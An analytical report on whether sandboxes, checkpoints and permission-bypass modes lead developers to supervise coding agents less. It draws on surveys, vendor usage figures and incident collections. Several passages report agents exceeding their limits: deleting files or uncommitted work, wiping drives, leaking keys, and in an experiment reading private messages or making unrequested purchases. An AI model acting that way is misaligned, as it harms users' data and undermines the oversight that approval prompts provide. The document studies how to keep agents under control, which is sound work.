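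Risk compensation could still occur even if accurate measurements showed no difference in autonomy between developers who use sandboxes and those who don't, because cautious people are probably more likely to use a sandbox. In the following made-up example of 100 cautious and 100 relaxed developers, using a sandbox raises the share who give their agents high autonomy by 15 percentage points in both groups.

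| | With a sandbox | Without a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious developers | 75 people, 45% give high autonomy | 25 people, 30% give high autonomy |
| Relaxed developers | 25 people, 75% give high autonomy | 75 people, 60% give high autonomy |
| All developers | 100 people, 52.5% give high autonomy | 100 people, 52.5% give high autonomy |

The sandbox makes everyone more willing to leave the agent alone, but the totals with and without it are identical because most of the people who use it were cautious to begin with. A survey that did not separate cautious developers from relaxed ones would therefore show no effect. The Munich researchers avoided this problem by assigning drivers to cabs at random.

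The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because people who use agents heavily may be more likely both to set up a sandbox and to give the agent freedom. The two would then be correlated even if the sandbox had no effect. A survey like this one would need good measures of caution and experience to rule out either error.

Self-reports are also unreliable here because people who approve prompts without really looking can't easily count how often they do it. Wu and colleagues asked about the past month or the most recent typical one, which makes remembering easier but doesn't solve this problem. If sandbox users become inattentive without noticing, their answers will look much like everyone else's.

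The survey also questioned each developer only once, so it cannot show whether sandbox use or reduced supervision came first. Even a strong association would have had two possible explanations. A developer may turn on a sandbox, feel safer and begin leaving the agent alone. Or she may decide to leave it alone, perhaps because the prompts annoy her or the latest model rarely makes mistakes, and turn on the sandbox to make that safer. In the second case the sandbox did not cause her to supervise less, although she might have hesitated to do so without one.

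## How checkpoints move review from before an action to after it

Under manual approval, a developer judges each edit before it happens, from a request on the screen. A checkpoint lets her return to an earlier state of the code, so she can let the edit go ahead, look at the result and undo it if it is wrong. Checkpoints can therefore reduce approvals without reducing review, as long as she does look at the result and the checkpoint can undo whatever went wrong.

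### What a checkpoint saves

Coding agents differ in when they save a state and what they can restore. The table compares four agents with Git commits, the saved versions developers had long before coding agents. Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the terminal, and Cline is an open-source agent that works inside code editors.

| | When it saves a state | What it can restore | What it misses |
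|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before each user message | Code, conversation or both | Shell commands, most subagent edits, linked files |
| Cursor | At each user message that leads to code changes | The agent's code changes | The developer's own edits |
| Gemini CLI | Before each call to a file-editing tool | Project files and conversation | Files outside the project |
| Cline | After each edit or command | Files, conversation or both | Files outside the project |
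| Git | When someone makes a commit | Committed files | The conversation, ignored files, files outside the repository |

In Claude Code, a developer can press Escape twice to open a list of their earlier messages and pick the one to return to. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Cursor users can roll back files by hovering over an earlier message and clicking an icon, according to a reply in the company's forum thread *Cursor 3*.

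Both tools save one checkpoint per message, so rewinding undoes more edits as runs grow longer. If a developer sends one request and the agent makes 40 edits, the only checkpoint for that request is from before the first edit. If five of the edits are bad, rewinding to that checkpoint also discards the 35 good ones.

Gemini CLI saves more often, though Google's *Checkpointing* explains that the feature is off by default. When it is on, the tool copies the project before each file edit into a shadow Git repository, separate from the project's own. It also saves the conversation and the edit about to run. Restoring the checkpoint brings back the request for that edit, so the developer faces the same decision again but knows how the edit turned out.

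Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a similar shadow repository, which stores a snapshot after every edit and every command. Cline can therefore restore project files that a shell command deletes, which Claude Code's checkpoints cannot do.

Like Claude Code, the research system for rewinding agents' work in *AgentRewind* (2026) cannot reverse changes to remote systems. The paper lists network requests and calls to external services among the effects that survive a rewind. Some vendors' checkpoints cover more than files. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, the online coding platform's checkpoints include connected databases. A user there may therefore be able to recover a table that the agent has wiped, but still cannot recall an email that it has sent.

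### What Git already offered

A developer can review an agent's work afterwards without any of these features. If she commits her work before sending a request, Git can show her every later change to the committed files, whether made by an editing tool, a shell command or the developer herself. She can then keep some changes and discard others, and Git keeps the history for as long as she wants it.

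The drawback is that she has to remember to commit. In Noam_Kleiner's forum thread *First class support for temporary changes*, one Cursor user had the impression that checkpoints were unreliable about half the time, especially after manual edits, and thought Git was far better for anyone who commits after every step. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent with a separate undo command built to handle uncommitted changes for users who don't know Git.

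Git also doesn't restore the conversation. If the agent misunderstood the request, the misunderstanding stays in the model's context for the next attempt unless the developer starts a new session. Restoring both the code and the conversation removes it.

Checkpoints therefore add more for developers who rarely committed before sending the agent a request than for those who always did. If checkpoints changed how closely people supervise agents, the change should be largest among developers who rarely committed.

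### What vendors said checkpoints were for

Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* (29 September 2025) introduced checkpoints under the heading "Execute long-running tasks with confidence". According to Anthropic, checkpoints let users "pursue more ambitious and wide-scale tasks" because they can always return to an earlier state of the code. In the same passage, Anthropic acknowledged the gap for shell commands and advised users to combine checkpoints with version control. It also recommended using checkpoints with subagents and background tasks, so that users could hand over broad jobs such as a large refactor (a reorganization of existing code).

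Amazon's coding tool Kiro got checkpoints that autumn too. Kiro's *Never lose your way*, dated 17 November 2025, invited developers to let the assistant "tackle ambitious refactors", knowing they could rewind. Both companies promoted checkpoints as a way to take on larger tasks, which is not quite the same as promoting fewer approvals, because a developer can still approve each edit in a large refactor by hand.

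Cline tells users that checkpoints "make auto-approve practical", because without them the agent could make many changes before anyone noticed a problem. It recommends turning on auto-approval for edits and commands, letting the agent finish, reviewing the final result and restoring an earlier checkpoint if something is wrong. Google's more modest aim for checkpoints in Gemini CLI is to let users experiment safely.

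These passages are good evidence that some vendors wanted users to move review to the end of the task, but not that users did so. Anthropic's launch would also make a poor natural experiment, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 became Claude Code's default model on the same day. If users delegated more in October 2025 than in August, the better model could explain the increase as well as the checkpoints could. Anthropic also wasn't the first to offer checkpoints, since Cursor's documentation already described automatic checkpoints in July 2025.

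### Forty approvals or one diff

Suppose a task takes 40 edits and a developer needs 15 seconds to read and approve each one. Approving them in advance takes ten minutes. If she auto-approves them all and reads the diff (the list of lines added and removed) at the end, she needs perhaps six minutes, because she sees related changes together and doesn't read edits the agent later overwrote.

Approving edits in advance lets her discover a wrong approach early. If she notices it at the eighth edit, after two minutes of reading, and takes another minute to correct the agent, she loses three minutes. When she reviews the diff instead, she finds out only at the end. She then spends two minutes rewinding and rewriting the request and six on a new diff, losing eight minutes in total.

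If *q* is the chance that the agent takes a wrong approach, and the second attempt succeeds, her average time in minutes is

10 + 3*q* when she approves in advance, and

6 + 8*q* when she reviews the diff.

Reviewing the diff takes less of her time unless *q* is above 80%. It also lets her do something else while the agent works, although a failed run still wastes the agent's running time and whatever she pays for it.

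The result depends on her being able to read the diff and undo the damage. The table shows her average time in minutes when those assumptions change, with *q* at 20% except in the second row.

| Case | Approving 40 edits | Reviewing one diff |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 10.6 | 7.6 |
| The agent takes a wrong approach 80% of the time | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| The diff takes 12 minutes to read instead of six | 10.6 | 14.8 |
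| There is also a 2% chance of losing a day's uncommitted work | 14.4 | 17.2 |

The last row is based on a 480-minute working day and the assumption that reading the requests in advance would prevent 60% of such losses. If the chance of one is just over 1%, that is enough to cancel the three minutes she saves in the first row.

That kind of loss is more likely to come from a shell command that also runs without her approval than from the 40 edits, which a checkpoint can reverse. She can keep most of the saving by auto-approving edits but still answering prompts for commands. Claude Code's acceptEdits mode comes close to this, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* recommends it to people who want to review changes "after the fact". But the mode also lets the agent run a few shell commands in the project folder without asking, including `rm`, which deletes files. A checkpoint can't restore a file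 deleted this way, so she needs a commit or another copy.

The third row may be the more common problem. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. A developer who can't finish reading a diff will probably skim it, and then the checkpoint has reduced her review more than it has postponed it.

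It is also harder to reject a finished diff than a single edit in advance, because rejecting the diff means discarding work that may be mostly right. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved agent code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. A quick rewind should make it easier to reject the code, but the user still needs something to replace it.

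### When rollback comes too late

Cline tells users that with checkpoints, the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero", but in the worst cases recovery is often difficult or impossible. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026, and examined the consequences in 207 that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Of the cases where they could tell whether the user could recover, 31% were easy to fix, for example by restoring files from Git, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved at least some permanent harm.

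People rarely post about a bad edit they undid in ten seconds, so the share of all agent mistakes that are permanent must be far below 40%. The reports are more useful for showing where undo fails. About 42% involved harm outside the project folder, which most checkpoints and the project's Git history don't cover. In other reports, the agent destroyed uncommitted work or leaked a password or key, which no rollback can make secret again. The agent can also delete the folder where Git keeps the project's history.

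Rollback also requires someone to notice the problem. In cases where the user's awareness was known, 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed later, and 8% had not noticed. Requiring approval in advance would not have caught all of these problems, since a request to run a build command doesn't show which files the build will affect.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back every file change, including those made by shell commands or outside the project, until the user has reviewed the whole set. But it asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive file, because nobody can undo a read. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed the user less. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. Moving review to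 the end can evidently work well if the user can undo everything they no longer approve beforehand, which isn't the case with Claude Code's checkpoints.

### How often users roll back

There appear to be no published figures on how often users restore a checkpoint, or on how much they delegated before and after checkpoints became available. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* comes closest to a usage figure when it says, without giving data, that OpenDev's users rarely need to undo anything older than the last dozen or so operations.

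Records of real sessions show how much agent code people discard, but not how. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analyzed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to have them logged. Of the code that agents produced, 59.4% survived into the developers' commits, and people deleted 29.8% before committing. They may have restored a checkpoint, used Git or deleted the lines by hand. The dataset also contains more than 54,000 "checkpoints", but these are session records linked to commits, so their number doesn't show how often people rewound.

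The same records suggest that users already do much of their correcting after the agent has finished. In Claude Code sessions, they interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns but objected to its work afterwards in 45.7%, for example by pointing out an error or rejecting the result. Many of these objections were requests to fix the work. A low rollback rate therefore would not show that users had stopped reviewing, because they could check everything at the end and ask for fixes instead of rolling back.

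The remaining evidence is about what developers say they want. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy and sorted the 175 written answers into categories, with some answers in more than one. In 115 answers (66%), developers asked for agents that do the work reliably, and in only 34 (19%) they asked for reversibility. The reversibility category also included sandboxes and other ways of limiting damage, so fewer than 34 answers may have been about undoing changes.

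An open-ended question like this tends to undercount features that people already have. About 79% of respondents used Claude Code, which had offered checkpoints for almost a year by then, and a developer who is content with them has no reason to ask for them. Comparing answers to two of the survey's questions avoids part of this problem. Ninety of the respondents also said what single thing they would fix or add. They mentioned reversibility about as often there (9%) as in their answers about autonomy (13%), a difference small enough to be chance. But they asked for firmer limits on the agent more often when the question was about autonomy (32%, compared with 12%). The lack of an undo button does not seem to have been the main thing keeping these developers from delegating more.

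## Approval fatigue and the spread of permission-bypass modes

Developers may turn off permission prompts because there are too many of them, whether or not a sandbox or checkpoint protects their work. Nearly everything an agent asks to do is harmless, so a developer finds that reading a prompt rarely changes her answer. She reads each one less carefully and eventually switches to a setting that approves everything.

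In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026), two engineers on Amazon's Kiro, describe this sequence among their own users. Each prompt made sense by itself, but the prompts added up on longer tasks, and after enough of them many users turned on `trust-all-tools`, Kiro's bypass mode. The evidence is much stronger for the earlier steps than for the last one.

### What approval rates can and can't show

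Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent products, and write that one request to reorganize some code can trigger dozens of them in Claude Code. Kiro's command-line tool asked for approval before 15.8% of tool calls during one week, and users approved 97.1% of the requests, which works out to four or five refusals per 1,000 tool calls.

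In its article on building auto mode, a feature it launched in March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, it put the rate at 97% and suggested that many users were approving by reflex.

But a high approval rate doesn't by itself show inattention. If 1% of requests should be refused, a developer who reads every request and always decides correctly will still approve 99% of them, only one percentage point less than a developer who approves everything without reading.

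Requests that deserve a refusal seem rare. When Amazon staff tried Kiro's new AI reviewer, it blocked under 1% of the actions it judged and passed about 2% to the user. The reviewer can be wrong, so these figures are only a rough guide. If the true share of requests that deserve a refusal is also about 1% in Claude Code, at least two thirds of the refusals there are for reasons other than danger.

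The rise from 93% to 97% means that the refusal rate fell by more than half. Growing fatigue could explain this, but so could better models that make fewer bad requests. The mix of users answering prompts may also have changed, since some had moved to auto mode by August. Anthropic hasn't said what period or which users either figure covers.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. This shows that users don't approve everything. It is weaker evidence that they neglect permission requests, because a plan contains many choices and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. Even a careful reader would find much less to object to in a request to run the tests.

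Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands avoids this problem. The 1,053 paid testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The catch rate fell from about 17% at first to about 5% after 50 prompts, which fatigue would explain.

Most testers failed even early on, though. If every tester had done as well as those who saw the planted command early, the overall success rate would have been 17% instead of 13.6%. Testers may have brought the habit of clicking yes from their ordinary work. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline is based on comparing different people. Unless Anthropic randomized the command's position, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been faster clickers all along.

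In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee who reads them said doing so was exhausting.

### Whether fewer prompts make people more careful

If people approve bad requests because harmless ones have worn them out, removing the harmless ones should reduce bad approvals. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) allows a small test of this. In its experiment, 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

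One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model allowed eight of the necessary actions and left the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. The third group first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Group | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when prompted | Overreach blocked in total |
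|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Model allowed some actions | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Wrote standing rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The first two groups give the cleaner comparison, because everyone in them had to decide on the same seven bad requests. The first group saw these among 11 necessary requests, and the second among only three. The second group approved slightly more of the bad requests, though the difference is small enough that it could be chance. Removing most of the harmless prompts did not visibly make people more careful.

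The third group's result is stranger, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Selection explains part of this. Anyone who chose "never" for a category no longer saw prompts about it, so the more permissive people were left to answer them. But selection can't explain why the group also blocked less overreach in total. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's design can't confirm that, because the groups differed in several ways and the later recruits all went into the third group.

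Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach because nobody had asked for the call. Without that action, the three approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, in the same order.

Eighteen decisions in about 11 minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a developer would treat a two-hundredth prompt. It does show that people can refuse a fair number of requests under good conditions. Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 60% of the overreach, far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. Yan described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had frequent reasons to say no. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among many ordinary ones. The people and tasks were too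 different for an exact comparison, but the rarity of bad commands and their technical wording are both plausible reasons for the lower rate in Anthropic's test.

### How bypass modes spread

According to Jia and Sekaran's September 2026 article for Docker, *What is YOLO Mode?*, Cursor was the first well-known agent to offer a bypass mode. Cursor introduced "Yolo Mode", which let its agent run terminal commands automatically, on 17 December 2024. It later extended the mode to outside tools connected to the editor (*0.46.x · Changelog*). A reply in the forum thread *Where is the YOLO mode configuration in 1.0?* explains that the company had renamed it auto-run mode by version 1.0. Cursor added its sandbox only in version 2.0.

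Claude Code's bypass mode also came before its sandbox, which was added in October 2025. The agent was released as a research preview on 24 February 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025). ClaudeLog's unofficial *Claude Code Release Notes* already linked to an article on skipping permissions when the newest version was 1.0.54. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Changelog* (2025) dates a later version, 1.0.88, to 22 August, so the bypass mode existed by then.

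Codex's `--full-auto` flag removed the approval prompts but kept the agent inside a sandbox that let it write only to the project and a temporary folder, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*. OpenAI deprecated the flag in version 0.128.0 and removed it from a test release of version 0.152.0.

| Agent | Bypass setting | Earliest known date | Later changes | Older than the agent's sandbox? |
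|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Yolo Mode | 17 December 2024 | Renamed auto-run mode; the closest current setting is Run Everything | Yes |
| Claude Code | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | By 22 August 2025 | Also a permission mode, `bypassPermissions` | Yes |
| Codex | `--full-auto` | Unclear | Deprecated, then removed | No, it relied on the sandbox |
| Codex | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` | Unclear | Still listed in September 2026 | No, it switches the sandbox off |
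| Gemini CLI | `--yolo` | By September 2026 | Also `--approval-mode yolo` | Unclear |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | `--allow-all`, also `--yolo` | By September 2026 | None known | Unclear |

The second Gemini setting appears in the release notes of agentabi, a tool that lets other programs run several coding agents. The dates for Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI come from Jia and Sekaran's list, and both settings are probably older than those dates.

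Developers could run agents without prompts in Cursor and Claude Code before either product had a built-in sandbox, so the sandbox can't have led these companies to offer a bypass mode. The same argument doesn't work for checkpoints, because Cursor already had them when it introduced Yolo Mode, and in that release it made them persist after the editor restarted. The dates also show only when developers could turn off the prompts, and many more may have done so after sandboxes arrived.

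### How many people use them

The best counts of bypass-mode use come from vendors. Giri and Raina report that 13.4% of sessions in Kiro's command-line tool began with `trust-all-tools` on, in the same week as the 97.1% approval rate. Anthropic's August article reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode.

These are shares of sessions, and the shares of users could be different. If one user in ten always bypasses the prompts and runs three times as many sessions as each of the others, who never bypass them, 25% of sessions start in bypass mode. Neither company says how many of the sessions ran inside a container or a virtual machine, where turning off prompts is much less dangerous than on an ordinary laptop.

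Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is hard to interpret because "don't ask again" may apply to only one kind of command, and the figure includes users who did either of these things only once.

But standing rules can be almost as permissive as a bypass mode. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow something nearly as broad, such as any Python program. If those are shares of all active users, almost everyone who writes a rule writes a very broad one. Wang and colleagues note that "always allow" clicks widen an agent's permissions and that nothing later narrows them.

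UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories and found that 14.5% let the agent run any Python program without asking, 22.2% let it delete files with `rm`, and only 1.1% forbade anything. These files list particular commands that the agent may run, so a developer who has allowed `rm` still gets prompts for commands that she hasn't allowed. UpGuard nevertheless warned in its press release of widespread "YOLO Mode" risks and said that one in five developers grant "unrestricted workstation access".

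Other counts are far lower. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,660 agent setups in public repositories and found broad permission to run commands in 67 of them, or 2.5%. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found explicit permissions of any kind in only 31 of 6,145 configuration files, about 0.5%.

The gap probably reflects the choice of files more than developers' behavior. UpGuard collected local settings files, which exist mainly to store permissions, while the 6,145 files included written instructions for Copilot and rules for Cursor. Developers usually keep local settings out of public repositories, so UpGuard's sample may also overrepresent careless or inexperienced users. Most importantly, none of these files can be used to measure how common bypass modes are, because someone who turns on bypass mode with a flag when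 starting the agent leaves no trace in them.

Even a single rule can be hard to interpret. UpGuard counted permission to use `find`, which appeared in 29% of the files it examined, as dangerous because `find` can run other commands. Kapner and colleagues did the same at first, but dropped 62 of their findings after reading in Claude Code's documentation that such a rule doesn't cover uses of `find` that run commands or delete files. UpGuard's data are about eight months older, so the exception may not have existed when it collected them.

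### Why accident reports can't give a rate

Zhong and colleagues identified auto-approval as a contributing cause in 80 of the 290 public reports of agents misusing files, or 28%. The similarity between this figure and the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode does not show that bypassing the prompts adds almost no danger.

The comparison doesn't work because only 97 of the 290 reports concerned Claude Code, and they cover about two years, during which the use of bypass modes may have changed a lot. The 290 also include 83 reports of weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. To calculate an accident rate, researchers would need to know how many sessions ran with and without auto-approval, and how many accidents of each kind went unreported.

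Reporting could be biased in either direction. Most of the reports came from GitHub issues, where people complain about faults in the software. A developer who turned off the prompts herself may be too embarrassed to file an issue, or may blame herself for the loss. But people may be more likely to post on social media about an agent that wiped a drive in YOLO mode, because it makes a good story.

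The reports are better evidence that prompts can fail even when users see them. In 31 of them, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Turning off prompts like these removes less protection than turning off prompts the developer can understand.

### Whether friction drives people to bypass modes

Vendors have an incentive to say that prompts drive people to bypass modes, because several of them now sell an AI reviewer as the remedy. Their evidence is mostly anecdotal. According to Anthropic, permission fatigue was pushing engineers at the payroll company Gusto toward bypassing the checks entirely. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a member of Gusto's AI tools team recalls that the fatigue had slowed people down. Giri and Raina quote users who were tired of approving every request, but these complaints don't show that the users turned the prompts off.

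A small amount of independent evidence also supports this. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster, and that they sometimes go straight to bypassing permissions. Zhong and colleagues also conclude that users accept the risk of YOLO mode because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. But 22.4% of respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey refuse to give blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time.

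Some people may use bypass modes because they want an agent to work while they are away, rather than because they are tired of prompts. In Anthropic's article on auto mode in production, a developer started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m., and the developer found three finished pieces of work in the morning. An unanswered permission prompt at 10:05 would have stalled the work overnight.

The two motives predict different responses to a sandbox. Suppose that an agent prompts before 15.8% of its actions, as Kiro did, and that a sandbox removes 84% of those prompts, as Anthropic reported for its own staff. The agent then prompts before about 2.5% of its actions. A developer who was tired of clicking should be much happier. But if prompts occur independently, the chance that a run of 200 actions finishes without one is

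(1 − 0.025)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

In practice prompts tend to cluster, so the real chance is higher, but someone who wants to go to bed still can't rely on it. She has to allow everything in advance, use a reviewer that rarely asks, or tell the agent to skip any action that would need approval and carry on.

A vendor could test whether permission prompts lead users to turn on bypass mode by giving a random group of users a longer built-in list of safe commands that run without a prompt. If a smaller share of that group turned on bypass mode than of other users, prompts would be part of the cause. The vendor could also check whether individual users are more likely to switch after a week with many prompts than after a week with few, though busy weeks differ in other ways. No vendor appears to have published either analysis.

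Outside researchers have less data. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests using permission settings to compare projects that give agents a lot of freedom with projects that supervise them closely. The history of a settings file could also show when a developer loosened permissions. But in the data used in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, 58% of agent configuration files had been committed only once, so most have no recorded changes to study.

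### A sandbox as the safer way out

If friction drives people to bypass modes, a sandbox could reduce harm even while it increases auto-approval. Anthropic presents both the sandbox and the bypass flag as solutions to approval fatigue. A developer who would otherwise turn off every prompt on her laptop might be content with a sandbox that removes most of them.

The sandbox's effect on expected harm depends on how its users worked before they switched to it. In the earlier model of when watching is worth the time, expected harm per task was $20 for a developer who watches the agent without a sandbox, $30 for one who leaves it alone in a leaky sandbox, and $50 for one who leaves it alone with no protection. Suppose that 75 of 100 developers watch the agent and approve its actions by hand, while the other 25 use bypass mode without a sandbox and leave the agent alone. Suppose 30 of the 100 then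 switch to the leaky sandbox and let it approve their commands.

| Who switches to the sandbox | Developers auto-approving | Expected harm for 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25 | $2,750 |
| 30 who approved by hand | 55 | $3,050 |
| 20 who approved by hand, 10 who used bypass mode | 45 | $2,750 |
| 10 who approved by hand, 20 who used bypass mode | 35 | $2,450 |

Auto-approval rises whenever a developer switches from manual approval to a sandbox, but total expected harm can rise, stay the same or fall. With the leaky sandbox, each developer who switches from manual approval increases expected harm by $10, and each who switches from bypass mode reduces it by $20. The total therefore stays the same if one in three of the sandbox's users would otherwise have bypassed the prompts. The good sandbox in the same model has an expected harm of only $5, so every switch to it reduces harm.

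To find out which row is closest to the truth, a vendor would need to compare the same users' settings before and after it released a sandbox. Cursor could have done this during its staged rollout. If use of its bypass mode had fallen among customers who had the sandbox but not among similar customers still waiting, the sandbox would be the likely reason. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic has published such a comparison. Claude Code's 25% figure dates from about ten months after its sandbox arrived, so the sandbox clearly didn't eliminate bypassing. Without a figure from before October 2025, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the sandbox reduced it.

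Sandboxes can also push people toward bypass modes. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of sandboxes that fit the work badly, for example by blocking tests or builds while leaving important files exposed. They write that repeated requests to rerun commands outside the sandbox lead users to disable it. In the Cursor forum thread *No option to use allowlist without sandbox*, a user complained that the only choices were to approve everything by hand, use a sandbox that the models didn't seem to understand, or run everything. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), by June 2026 Cursor had deprecated the mode that combined an allowlist with the sandbox, and its documentation listed a mode called Allowlist.

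## What usage data show about experienced users and better models

Even without a sandbox or checkpoint, developers may supervise agents less because they have learned how the agents behave or because newer models make fewer mistakes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the fullest evidence on both. It drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

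### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used what Anthropic calls full auto-approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns at around 10 sessions to about 9% later on.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder, by contrast, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but only to 9% of turns.

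### What counts as full auto-approval

Anthropic's article describes full auto-approval only in a chart caption, as letting Claude run "without any manual approval". This could mean a setting, such as bypass mode, or any session in which the user happened to approve nothing by hand, and the two definitions would count different sessions.

| Session | Counts if the setting must approve everything | Counts if the user approved nothing by hand |
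|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode | Yes | Yes |
| Manual approval, but the agent only reads project files | No | Yes |
| Standing rules happen to cover every edit and command | No | Yes |
| Sandbox drops command prompts, and the user has auto-approved edits | No | Yes |
| The same sandbox, but the user approves one download | No | No |

The article doesn't say whether commands that a sandbox allows count as auto-approved. If they do, the sandbox could raise the figure without changing anyone's trust in the agent. Suppose a session would normally have five approval prompts, and the sandbox has an 84% chance of removing each one, based on the reduction Anthropic reported for its own staff. The session then has a 42% chance (0.84⁵) of needing no manual approval. Auto mode can't have raised the figure, because Anthropic launched it after the study.

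### Who reaches 750 sessions

The experience figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026. A user therefore had at most 152 days to reach 750 sessions, which takes about five sessions a day. Few newcomers use any tool that heavily, and those who do may have differed from other users from the start.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 newcomers are casual users who consistently auto-approve 17.5% of their sessions, and the other 100 are enthusiasts who auto-approve 42%. The average starts at about 20%. If only the enthusiasts reach their 750th session, the average rises to 42% by then, even though nobody has changed their habits.

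Anthropic could test this by following the same people from their first session to their 750th, but the article reports no such comparison. Some people seem to change, since about a third of respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful over time.

Because manual approval is the default, a developer who wanted auto-approval from the first day still had to find out how to turn it on. In the data, she would look like someone who had slowly learned to trust the agent. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise in auto-approval may come from users adjusting the product to preferences they already had.

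It also argues that the rise is gradual, which suggests that trust builds steadily. But the curve is a smoothed average over many users, so it would climb gradually even if each user switched to auto-approval abruptly, some after 30 sessions and others after 300.

Nobody in this group could reach 750 sessions until late in the period, when Claude Code had newer models and more safeguards than in September. Some of the apparent effect of experience could therefore be due to these changes.

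### Whether interruptions show that people are watching

A rise in interruptions per turn is weaker evidence of watching than it seems, because longer turns give users more time to interrupt. If a user is equally likely to interrupt in any minute, and interrupts 5% of turns of ordinary length, the chance of interrupting a turn *m* times as long is

1 − 0.95^*m*.

This reaches 9% when *m* is about 1.84, so if experienced users' turns lasted about 84% longer than newcomers', the whole rise could occur without anyone watching more closely. Anthropic's article doesn't give turn length by user experience. Interruptions per minute, or per hundred actions, would be a better measure.

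The averages also don't show that the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. Suppose all sessions have the same number of turns, and experienced users auto-approve 40% of theirs. If they interrupt 5% of turns in those sessions, the same rate as newcomers, and 11.7% of turns in the rest, their average is still 9%. To support its reading, Anthropic would need to report the interruption rate within auto-approved sessions.

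Some of the extra interruptions may also replace refusals. If a developer on manual approval sees three prompts in a turn and approves each with a probability of 97%, she refuses at least one prompt in about 9% of turns. At a 93% approval rate, she does so in about 20% of turns. Turning off the prompts eliminates these refusals, and four extra interruptions per hundred turns would replace fewer than half of them.

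Users' reasons for interrupting help show what they are watching for. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, which would be hard to do without following the work. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user could notice after time away. In 7%, the user had already received enough help, and in another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step personally. None of the common reasons Anthropic lists involves stopping a dangerous action, although the list is incomplete.

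Developers describe their own monitoring in a similar way. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Asked why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers do seem to monitor their agents, but mostly for quality control.

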